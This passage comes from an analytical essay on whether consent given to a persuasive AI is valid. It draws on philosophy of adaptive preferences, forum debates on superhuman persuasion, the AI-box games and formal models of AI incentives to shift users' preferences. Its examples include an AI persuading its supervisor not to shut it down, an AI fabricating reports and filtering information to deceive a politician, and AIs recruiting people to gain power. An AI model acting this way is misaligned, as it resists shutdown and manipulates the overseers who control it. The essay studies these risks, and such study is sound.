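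Enoch applies this to adaptive preferences. A teenager who wants above all to be a great composer learns that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy is adaptive only if she comes to prefer it even to being a great composer, and not just to law. Enoch sees no lack of autonomy here. He does see one in a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who endorses this wholeheartedly. Her preference passes tests like Frankfurt's, which look for conflict within the person, but Enoch argues that it isn't autonomous, because injustice towards her shaped it.

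The injustice has to shape the preference in the right way. If kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano and he comes to love playing, that love may be perfectly autonomous. But if someone lied to the teenager about her musical prospects and she later lets a friend take her instruments, her consent may lack its full force, even though the friend wasn't the liar. If she had simply lacked talent, the friend could have taken them with a clear conscience.

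Such people's choices lose the protection that nonalienation would give, but Enoch doesn't conclude that others may overrule them. Sovereignty still counts, and outsiders often can't tell what shaped a preference. People can also abuse the charge of manipulation. The writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists of inferring that sellers had manipulated poorer consumers merely because those consumers chose differently than the economists would have. The supervisor's employer could make the same mistake if it treated her decision to leave the AI on as proof that the AI had manipulated her.

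Enoch's criterion applies to the supervisor only if she was wronged, and he adds that the wrong can't be the same loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. Reading her private messages without permission would qualify, as would lying to her. If the AI used only what she had freely told it and said only true things, it may have done her no separate wrong. Her preference could still fall short of autonomy for another reason, since Enoch claims to have found only one source of the problem.

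Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers counterexamples. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes self-sufficiency, but he can't overcome the oppression alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. He gradually comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression shaped this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous. Pettigrew also imagines an unjust society that believes boys are naturally wise and lets them do as they like, but corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The women grow up with sounder values than the men, and Pettigrew is reluctant to say that those values lack autonomy.

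Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. Imagine a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and in which both come to want what they get. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, not counting those that are adaptive in the bad way. But for Enoch, whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter. An AI that first shaped people's wants and then fulfilled them would raise the same problem. Enoch can reply that we recognise many injustices, such as fraud and violence, without first checking whose preferences are satisfied. That reply works for an AI that commits fraud, but not for one whose only suspicious feature is how well people's wants have come to fit what it provides.

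### Room and resources to decide

In his 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew shifts attention from the injustice to how it forms a preference. The friend who gives away her ornament was under threat of punishment from her family. She might have slipped up if she had only pretended to be selfless, so it was safer to become selfless. The threat left her little room to decide what to want.

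Pettigrew's second case is a patient whose illness will leave her unable to work. An experimental operation might cure her or kill her, and she consents to it. Films, schools and politicians have taught her all her life that only productive lives have value, and that only the kind of work she is losing is productive. Nobody threatens her, and she has room to think, but she lacks the resources for it, such as access to other ideas about what makes a life worthwhile. Pettigrew holds that her consent is "less than fully effective", and that the surgeon does not act well by operating.

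Another case is Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt gives in. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive come to seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective. The pressure was unjust, but it only brought Holt into long contact with parenthood, and Holt made up their own mind about it. That judgment may not have been entirely free, since a parent who can't give the child back has a strong motive to find the games rewarding. Still, Holt saw both the dull and the good sides of parenthood, whereas the patient never heard a rival view of what makes life worth living.

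Suppose the supervisor gets nearly all her information through the AI, which summarises her email, ranks her news and drafts the minutes of her meetings. It never threatens or hurries her, but it leaves out a colleague's memo about the backup system and puts every story about overworked nurses at the top of her news. She has ample room to decide, but the AI controls her resources. By Pettigrew's test, her agreement resembles the patient's. A warning that the AI is biased would help only if she had another source of information.

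If the AI arranged for her to spend a week at the hospital and left her to draw her own conclusions, her position would be closer to Holt's. But the AI would still have chosen the hospital over, say, the office of the engineer who wrote the security report, and contact with one side of a question is a poor substitute for contact with both. Applying Pettigrew's test to a single AI goes beyond what he argues, because his cases all involve strong, unjust social pressure and he leaves open whether other sources of pressure matter in the same way. Still, his reason for distinguishing the cases doesn't seem to depend on who restricts the person's choices or ideas.

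### Approval afterwards

The supervisor approves of her new wish, and perhaps later endorsement can make up for how the wish came about. Chwang (2009) argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent given after an act can sometimes make it permissible. If an officer has no time to warn a man about an unsafe bridge and pulls him back, the man's later consent may explain why the officer did nothing wrong.

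For Chwang, consent here means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain. Someone can be grateful without consenting in this sense. If thugs knock a traveller out and he misses a plane that then explodes, he may be very glad of the result and still think they owe him compensation. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to be cited but didn't mind, and told the student so.

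The obvious objection is that a brainwashed person would not mind either. Chwang answers that brainwashing causes equal trouble for prior consent. Nobody thinks a scientist may operate on people after brainwashing them into agreeing, yet we don't give up on prior consent. Chwang says that if a person had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion surely counts for more. If she had none, as with a child raised in a cult, we must ask whether her consent came through her rational faculties or bypassed them. Chwang leaves open exactly which ways of producing consent are legitimate.

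This defends later consent in principle but makes it much less useful as a test. If the supervisor doesn't mind what the AI did, we still have to find out whether its influence was legitimate before we know how much her not minding counts. A more persuasive AI makes the problem worse. On one reading that Chwang allows, a person may act if they justifiably expect the other to consent later. An AI that could reliably produce approval would always be justified in expecting it, and only an account of which causes of consent are legitimate, which is missing, could rule out its actions.

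Enoch's test is stricter. He accepts that someone can make a nonautonomous preference her own by endorsing it later, but she may first have to understand what was wrong with its origin, and the motives behind her endorsement must not have the same defect. The supervisor might pass this test if she read an explanation of how the AI had used her guilt, discussed it with people the AI hadn't influenced, and still wanted the AI left on. Her endorsement would fail after the second hour, because by then the AI had also changed the standards by which she judged its influence.

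### Agreement in advance

Getting consent before steering someone seems safer. A smoker might tell an AI to use any trick to make her hate cigarettes. If it succeeds, she arranged her new disgust herself, and Mele's condition on authentic values makes an exception for that. Enoch is more cautious. He finds such cases complicated, but thinks someone who deliberately brings about conditions that undermine her own autonomy is probably still not fully autonomous afterwards.

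A difficulty arises if a person who has consented changes her mind. In *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013), a man called Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve. The friend must not go ahead, even knowing that Alfred will regret backing out. Dougherty holds that, binding contracts and other moral considerations aside, present dissent always overrides past consent as long as the dissent is well formed, meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind. He argues that a rule favouring present dissent serves our interests best, because it keeps us flexible and reduces mistakes about whether we consent. Autonomy alone doesn't explain the rule, since a person bound by her own past decisions is still governing herself.

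A persuasive AI puts in doubt what counts as a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Andy Egan rewrote the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The song of Egan's Subtle Sirens changes what listeners want without driving them mad, and they then act on their new wants calmly and rationally. Odysseus, bound on his own earlier orders, now calmly asks the sailors to release him. Dougherty thinks they must, because otherwise they are holding a rational man against his will. When the audience at a philosophy conference voted on the question, 27 thought the sailors could keep him tied up and 10 disagreed. The vote doesn't settle whether a calm manner is enough, but it shows that thoughtful people disagree about it.

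The supervisor could give a similar order by writing to a colleague in the morning, "Shut it down at five, whatever I say after talking to it." At five she calmly tells him not to. Dougherty's reason for releasing Odysseus is weaker here, because a colleague who presses the switch is not holding anyone captive. Her employer may also reasonably prefer the judgement she made before the conversation.

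Consent to being influenced is harder to limit than consent to a piercing. A smoker who agrees to be made to hate cigarettes knows roughly what that would be like, but someone who agrees to let an AI "improve" her values can't foresee what she will want afterwards, and she may no longer want to use her right to withdraw. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a related "autonomy trap", in which people who let developers train AI on their personal data may be authorising systems that later shape their choices in quite different areas of life. Advance consent seems most trustworthy when it specifies a particular change and a method, and when someone outside the AI's influence can stop the process.

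### Can a manipulated choice still be autonomous?

Much of the case against manipulated consent assumes that manipulation damages autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because its victims are not in control of their own behaviour. Sarah Buss disputes this assumption, arguing that a manipulator usually relies on his target to make her own choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because courtship often involves a good deal of it and many people would not want to live without romantic love.

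Defenders of the usual view can say that false beliefs and pressure reduce autonomy in one good sense of the word, because they make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. They can also deny that the manipulation in courtship is wrongful. But even if Buss is right, consent could fail for another reason. A buyer who pays a fortune for a forged painting makes her own choice, but the forger still has no right to her money. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On that view, we should ask whether the AI broke an obligation to the supervisor, such as honesty about the backup system or respect for her private messages. We could then judge her consent without first deciding whether she was autonomous.

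### Whether validity comes in degrees

Consent is all-or-nothing in one respect, since a surgeon either may operate or may not, but it can be more or less defective. Enoch holds that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it and the more that injustice shaped it. Pettigrew likewise treats the friend's offer of the ornament as partly effective. So defective agreement can weaken a person's complaint without removing it.

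The standard an agreement must meet to count as consent plausibly depends on what it permits. If the supervisor leaves the AI running overnight, and she or a colleague can reconsider in the morning, her employer might reasonably accept her decision even though guilt partly influenced it. But the same amount of guilt would be a good reason to treat her agreement as invalid if, after the same conversation, she gave the AI permanent control of the hospital's systems.

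## Whether a far stronger persuader could steer anyone

How often agreements like the supervisor's arise depends on how many people an AI could win over and how much it could get them to agree to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has already beaten skilled humans at persuasion in text conversations. Nobody has tested whether an AI far more persuasive than the best humans could move most people on most matters, or make anyone want anything. The arguments about this come mostly from online forums and rest on analogies, history and thought experiments, not measurements.

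Superhuman persuasion would be hard to measure even if an AI were capable of it. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people use the phrase to mean different things, and that any strict test would soon become useless because developers would optimise for it. Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions. People who call superpersuasion impossible often imagine an AI that talks until the listener agrees, while others include blackmail, bribery and forged evidence. An AI that can threaten to publish the supervisor's private messages doesn't need to be eloquent, so the harder question is what it could do by talking alone.

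### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

One argument is that an AI could outdo the best human persuaders because it wouldn't share their limitations. A salesman has to guess what his customer is thinking, reply within seconds and keep his temper. An AI could study years of the supervisor's messages, try a hundred replies on a simulated version of her and send the one that worked best. The simulation would make mistakes. If it predicted each of her replies correctly nine times out of ten, it would get ten replies in a row right only about a third of the time. But the AI could plan again after each reply, as a chess player does after each move, so it wouldn't have to predict the whole exchange in advance.

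The forum user trevor1 thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could write a passage of 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30 per cent of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of a hundred words, which is far too many to try, so the AI would have to rely on an imperfect model of its readers. The number of possible strings also doesn't show that any of them would work, just as there are many ways to play noughts and crosses but none that beats a careful opponent.

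Those who think an AI could far surpass human persuaders reply that we shouldn't assume the best persuaders so far are the best possible. But some skills have low limits. Noughts and crosses is easy to play perfectly, while chess leaves room to improve far beyond the best humans, and we don't know which of the two persuasion is more like. Conversations are unpredictable, and people adapt to tricks they have seen before, which may limit how much skill can achieve.

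A better argument relies only on abilities that humans already have. Different people respond to different persuaders, so someone who would follow a preacher may be unmoved by a salesman. If one AI could play all these parts and choose the right one for each listener, it could persuade more people than any human, without being better than the best human at any single part. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the parts still work when an AI plays them. Words that are effective from a large, frightening man, or from a friend at church, may have no effect on a screen.

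An AI could also make many attempts. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the AI approaches a hundred strangers, but a poor one if it approaches the supervisor a hundred times, because she may grow warier or refuse each time for the same good reason.

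Cults and political movements show that people can sometimes remake what others want. Hitler joined a party with a few dozen members in 1919 and ruled Germany by 1933. But his rise may owe more to circumstances than to his gifts as a speaker. If talent were the main cause, we would expect famous politicians to have risen to power repeatedly in different political environments, and they seldom have. Rasputin's hold over the Tsar and Tsarina depended largely on their belief that he could heal their son. Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers as well as words. None of these cases shows that a persuader could remake the values of any listener he chose.

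### An adviser that controls the evidence

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, rejects the comparison with a salesman. (A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) It imagines a busy politician whose AI has given him excellent advice for years. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now tries to convince him that a trusted adviser is undermining him, which is false.

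The AI tells the politician so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent, a think tank publishes graphs that make the adviser's record look poor, and angry emails arrive from constituents. The AI fabricated the think tank's report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, it shows him the weakest arguments it can find. He thinks hard and still believes the AI, because it has usually been right.

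The post doubts the usual reply that the truth will come out, since the AI may filter what the politician reads, and he may treat a single dissenting voice as one argument against many. A rival AI could expose the lie if it had the motive and the opportunity. He could also distrust all AI advice, but then he might lose to competitors who used it.

The story is plausible for a claim that fits what the politician already thinks possible. The post concedes that an AI with these advantages might still be unable to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. The AI in the story also changes a belief and leaves the politician's values alone. He wants a loyal staff throughout, but ends up dismissing a loyal man. An AI in that position could therefore control many decisions without being able to make people want whatever it liked.

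### Why a small advantage may be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would need to be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans. The post answers a friend of the author's who believed in something like an efficient market for power, where other people notice and push back when someone finds a new way to gain influence. The author replies that dictators have nevertheless taken over countries and ruled them for life. An AI could support several ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed. Luck matters, but an AI could wait for it, as Lenin did through years of failure before a war gave him his chance.

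According to the post, adults rarely convert to a new religion, but an AI might target children, as religions have. The post also cites chatbot users who have developed delusions, and calls the heads of AI companies obvious targets because their products reach almost a billion people. One reader imagines a more modest scenario, in which a likeable AI brings together about five capable people who would not otherwise trust each other, and they seek power for it.

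This argument doesn't depend on a high upper limit to persuasion, because a persuader who can choose his listeners can look for willing ones. The AI might fail to persuade the supervisor with any argument and still stay on by persuading a colleague with access to the same switch. The argument therefore makes the danger more plausible without showing that any particular person would be unable to refuse. Its historical examples also overstate what persuasion can do, since dictators had police and armies to deal with people they hadn't persuaded.

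### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A comparison with chess supports him, because a program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI that can send only a few hundred words has a similar handicap, and its greater intelligence may not make up for it.

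How much this reassures us depends on the size of the handicap. A strong chess program that started one pawn down would still beat most people. An AI that can say only ten words to a stranger is severely handicapped, but much less so if it can talk with someone every day for a year and read their email. Many AI systems can also use images and sound.

A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that human persuasion may already be close to its limit, because our ancestors had more children if they persuaded others well. Evolution did not select for mathematical ability in the same way, so AI's progress in mathematics would be a poor guide to its progress in persuasion. Evolution may also have made people harder to persuade. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are sceptical of claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources, and that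 most propaganda and advertising has failed to persuade.

But these defences developed against other humans. A person who answers a question with six hundred careful words has spent time on it, which is some reason to trust him. An AI can write as much with almost no effort, and readers may trust it for the same reason until they learn not to. Mercier's evidence also mainly concerns mass messages, whereas a chatbot can answer each listener's doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that AI will probably become more persuasive soon, but adds that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits, which may eventually slow its gains.

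Listeners can also walk away. A man who ignores his mother's hint about flowers has to face her disappointment, but he can close his laptop on a chatbot. People often persuade others by offering money, status or company, and an AI may have little of these to offer. The supervisor could have ended her conversation after five minutes, but she would have needed a reason to leave, and an AI that is good at her job gives her reasons to stay. The politician can hardly walk away, because the AI's influence reaches him through his staff and his post.

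### Levels of superpersuasion

A forum post, which its author wrote in one day to give people something definite to disagree about, arranges the possibilities on a scale:

1. **Subhuman.** The AI can persuade you of some things, but not as well as a reasonably good salesman or someone in your personal life.
2. **Ordinary human.** It does as well as a friend who really wants something from you, or the best salesman at a local car dealership.
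3. **Charismatic leader.** It matches the most persuasive people in history and can get someone to devote their life to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.
4. **Hypnotic.** Its effects are much stronger than any human's, though still limited.
5. **Arbitrary behavioural control.** It can make you do anything your body is capable of, perhaps by playing a noise that moves your arm an inch to the left.

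The author thinks AI has already reached the subhuman level, and divides the hypnotic level in two. In the first version, an AI as skilled as a charismatic leader tailors its message to each of a huge number of people. In the second, it gets an individual to do things she would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. The author expects the limit to fall between the two.

The author would be very surprised if an AI could make people do anything it wanted by talking to them, partly because ordinary hypnosis seems to need a suggestible person in a suitable setting, and hypnotists generally can't make people harm themselves or others. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make those neurons sensitive to light and shine a light on the exposed brain. Speech gives much less access to the brain. An AI might also be unable to learn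 enough about a person's brain through conversation, or to compute what that brain would do next.

Even in mass persuasion, personal tailoring may help less than it seems. The author suspects that about a hundred types of message might work nearly as well as a separate one for every person. But if the scale is roughly right, an AI wouldn't need to reach the top of it to change what people want, since charismatic leaders have already changed what some of their followers want.

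### The AI-box role-plays

People had told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that developers could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer and refuse to let it out. He replied that the AI would make them want to let it out, and in 2002 he tested this in a game. He played the AI in a private text chat, and another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and would receive $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, for not releasing it. Both gatekeepers released it. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people had begun to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

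Nobody but the players can tell what produced Yudkowsky's three wins out of five, because they agreed to keep their conversations secret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who knew the method would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. They probably would, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper changed his mind about the danger, got caught up in the fiction or had some other motive. Yudkowsky says he didn't bribe anyone or break the spirit of the game.

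The gatekeepers were also volunteers already interested in these debates, so we can't infer much from them about people in general. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the method. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive to win. Yudkowsky's two defeats fit that explanation, but two games are too few to establish it.

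The results are hard to interpret in either direction because a human played the AI. A real superintelligence might do better than Yudkowsky, but the gatekeepers knew that nothing would escape if they gave in, and a real gatekeeper could have more protection. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the gatekeeper can't consult friends, and if he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that it has been supplied. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they give some reason to doubt people who say that nothing could persuade them, since the first two gatekeepers had said roughly that.

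### Whether an AI could make your decision for you

Suppose the highest estimates are right, and an AI could foresee how the supervisor would respond to anything it might tell her. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, another forum post, suggests that her control would then be an illusion, because the AI could bring about whichever choice it preferred. Several readers replied that an AI with this power might not use it. If it cared exactly when a man sipped his water, it would arrange even that, but if it had no preference, it could leave him alone. Another reader thought that chaos might put some outcomes beyond any AI's control.

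Vladimir Nesov argues in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* that even an AI with perfect foresight could not make your decisions for you. The laws of physics already govern everything you do, yet you still decide, and the same is true in a world shaped by a superintelligence. But you can decide only if you exist and are able to function, so if an AI overwrites you, by force or by subtle manipulation, whatever your body does next is not your decision.

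Nesov imagines an AI showing you a formal proof of what you will do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, in which case it was wrong. It determines your action only if you are the kind of person who defers to such proofs. One reader objected that people often wrongly believe they can ignore an influence. The same reader treated a person as a function of many inputs. The proof alone may not produce the action, but an AI that also arranges the other inputs may be able to guarantee it.

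Another reader compared this to boiling water. Someone who puts a kettle on the stove doesn't direct the individual molecules, but he does control whether the water boils. In the same way, the supervisor might do all the deliberating herself while the AI chose everything she deliberated about. Her reasoning would be the immediate cause of her decision, but the AI would still have determined the result.

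Nesov answers that a strongly manipulated person is "no longer present", so the outcome doesn't show what she would have decided. Nesov grants that this idea is not very useful for keeping a person present, but thinks it helps in working out what an AI would have to preserve. For example, an AI can't respect your decisions by telling you what they are if you just wait to be told. But the argument doesn't protect someone who fears losing control, because it only describes that loss in different terms.

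Nesov's view also needs a way to tell when an influence has overwritten a person. A reader raised the case of a cult follower who obeys every instruction but could stop. If he did, the original person would seem to be back. The supervisor changed her mind about one machine, and it would be strange to say that she had disappeared. Nesov proposes that each person has something like a membrane, which separates influences that leave her intact from influences that warp her. He doesn't say exactly where it lies, so although his view implies that an overwritten person's agreement is not her own, we can't use it to decide whether the AI has overwritten the supervisor.

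### A well-meaning persuader with a mistaken moral view

An AI could also do harm by persuading people of something it sincerely believed. Suppose it cares about patients, thinks about medical ethics for longer than any human could, and wrongly concludes that hospitals should stop treating anyone over eighty. It explains its reasoning openly, and nobody can find the mistake. If it were persuasive enough, it could convince a whole society to adopt this policy permanently.

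This worry is worse for moral questions because there is no straightforward way to check the answers. People who accept a faulty moral principle can go on thinking it is right, since it may never fail as visibly as a faulty bridge. If a developer trained an AI on philosophers' grades of its moral arguments, the training would reward whatever the philosophers found convincing, whether or not it was right. Formal proofs would help with only some questions.

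One tentative proposal is to penalise the AI whenever raters approve a provably wrong argument, in the hope that it would learn to be persuasive only when it was right. Its author thinks this probably wouldn't work. An AI might learn to avoid provable errors and still argue irresistibly for false claims that nobody could disprove. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, predicts that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes, and considers it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful.

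This AI may not be manipulating anyone. It hides nothing, applies no pressure and offers what it takes to be good reasons, so people who agree with it might give valid consent to a terrible policy. They can reject its argument, but that doesn't help much if they can't see what is wrong with it. The supervisor could adopt a rule of never acting on an argument just because she can't answer it. Although this would make her safer from clever mistakes, she would also ignore some correct but difficult arguments. Waiting before doing anything irreversible seems a better precaution, because it gives critics time to find the flaw, unless the AI has persuaded them too.

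## What formal models predict of an AI that satisfies changing preferences

An AI that could persuade almost anyone would still need a reason to do it. Computer scientists look for such reasons with formal models, which specify what an AI can do, how a person responds and what earns a high score. They then calculate which behaviour scores best. These models show that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences can have a reason to change them, even if its designers never intended that.

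Formal models usually start from a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the change. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. The reward function stays fixed, which works for chess because checkmate is worth the same on any move. That makes it a poor fit for the supervisor, who wanted the AI off before their conversation and running afterwards.

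### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person, such as whether the AI is on or off.
- Θ (theta), the views the person could come to hold. A view θ includes anything that affects how she scores events, such as her values, beliefs and mood.
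- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to view θ′, given the present state, her present view and the AI's action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person with view θ gives when the AI takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′. Each view has its own reward function.

Because T covers the person's view as well as the world, the AI's actions can change what she wants. Each view has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps at which she no longer holds that view. In the morning, the supervisor can disapprove of something the AI will do that evening, even though she will approve of it by then. Carroll and colleagues call views "cognitive states". They avoid the word "preferences" because current methods of learning what people want can't separate a preference from a passing mood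 or a false belief.

Write rₜ(θ) for the score that view θ gives to step t, and suppose the AI plans for n steps, a number known as its horizon. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every view the person could come to hold. In symbols:

∄π ∀θ ∈ Θ: π ∈ arg max E[r₀(θ) + r₁(θ) + … + rₙ₋₁(θ)]

Here π is a policy and E is the expected value. If a case is unambiguous, the designer can pick a policy that ranks first under every view. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose scores count.

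### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original view. Original Bob gives minus 100 to each step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to each step at which it does nothing. Converted Bob gives 100 to being shown them and minus 100 to doing nothing. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example, about exercise, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

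Over ten steps, original Bob would score a policy of never showing him conspiracies at 100 in total and a policy of always showing them at minus 1,000. Converted Bob would score the first at minus 1,000 and the second at 1,000. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the designer scores each step by whatever view Bob holds at that step. The totals depend on how far ahead the AI plans:

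| Steps | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first act of influence scores minus 100 because Bob still holds his original view, and every later one scores 100. The AI's total is therefore zero after two steps. From three steps on, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him, and each further step adds 90 to the lead. One table in the paper's appendix implies a threshold of one step and another implies two, but the scores support the main text's threshold of three.

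The AI needs no hostility to Bob, and no goal of its own beyond his satisfaction. Over ten steps he is satisfied nine times.

### Measuring influence against doing nothing

People change their minds without AI, so a change in Bob's view doesn't by itself show that the AI influenced him. Carroll and colleagues compare how his views develop with an inaction baseline, which is how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the baseline is the probability distribution P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | π₀) over sequences of views. A policy influences Bob if it produces a different distribution. A way of scoring policies creates an incentive for influence if every top-scoring policy influences him.

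This definition includes accidental influence. An AI trained only to act unpredictably would count as having an incentive for influence if it happened to change people's views, even though it gained nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues chose a broad definition because side effects can do as much harm as deliberate influence. The definition also leaves open whether an influence is good or bad.

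Inaction is often hard to define. A recommender system has to show something, and in one example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. In the supervisor's case, the AI's inaction could mean staying silent while she shuts it down, or sending her the hospital status report it sends every evening.

Nobody can observe the baseline directly either, because the same person can't live through the same week both with and without the AI. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating travellers who use recommender systems over several days, so the researchers can run the same days with and without them. The results apply to real people only to the extent that the simulation accurately models how people change.

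### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI's behaviour. They apply the rules to Bob and also to Derek, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He never starts on his own. His AI could motivate him, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it and rate each further step minus 10.

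The table shows what the AI does under each rule if Bob starts with his original view and Derek starts with his ambition. The AI plans for at least three steps under every rule except the myopic one.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), each step by the view held at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θₙ), every step by the last view | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
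| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀), every step by the first view | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ rₜ averaged over the views he would have held at step t without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | Σ rₜ(θₜ), but only among policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
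| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*), every step by one chosen view θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No total; the policy must suit every view at least as well as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The real-time rule is the one that converted Bob. It resembles the training of recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The rule can favour influencing a person even if he would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. Suppose he originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, whereas influencing him until the last step earns 185, because he gives everything higher scores once influenced.

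Defending the rule by saying that the influenced person is better off works only if the two views score on the same scale, and people can't easily report their preferences on such a scale. Original Bob could protect himself by changing his score from minus 100 to minus 10,000, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Final scoring gives an AI the most freedom to influence people because it ignores everything they thought beforehand. It seems wise because people often judge things better in hindsight. The AI gains by converting Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob, once converted, gives his own conversion a score of 100, and the designer judges the AI by this endorsement, which the AI itself produced. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on human ratings, where a rater judges an answer after it has affected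 her. They admit that the comparison stretches the model, since it treats every fragment of text as a step that might change her preferences.

If the AI scores everything by the person's first view, it gets no reward for winning over his later self, but it can trap him in the view he started with. If Bob starts as a believer and later doubts, the AI will try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a player at first cares only about serving finished dishes, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. An AI partner that served his first preference would stop him from putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would help the team, in case he came to like it. A partner that followed the real-time rule might block the plates until he took up onions, because each dish needs three onions and only one plate, which gives a player who enjoys onions more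 to enjoy.

Initial scoring can also lead an AI to push someone away from the preferences they started with. Derek becomes a poet because he wanted to, and from then on wishes he hadn't. The AI would behave the same way if he gave each step as a poet minus 10,000 instead of minus 10, because his later scores don't count.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a model of whole populations. Across varied experimental conditions, the more strongly the AI held to people's past preferences, the worse off the population was. Quickly updating the AI's picture of its users may offset some of the loss. But an AI that always follows people's latest preferences comes closer to real-time scoring, which would give it a reason to influence those preferences.

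The natural-shift rule accounts for how people change on their own. It protects Bob, who without the AI would have kept his original view, but not Derek, who would have kept his ambition and so gets what he wanted. Under this rule, the AI also doesn't try to improve on the natural course of events. If Bob had been drifting towards conspiracy theories anyway, the AI would increasingly serve the preferences he was going to have as a believer.

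The constrained rule lets the AI satisfy a person's current preferences only through policies that don't influence him. Under this rule, the AI leaves both Bob and Derek alone, but the rule would also prevent a therapist or a teacher from doing much of their job. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only inaction.

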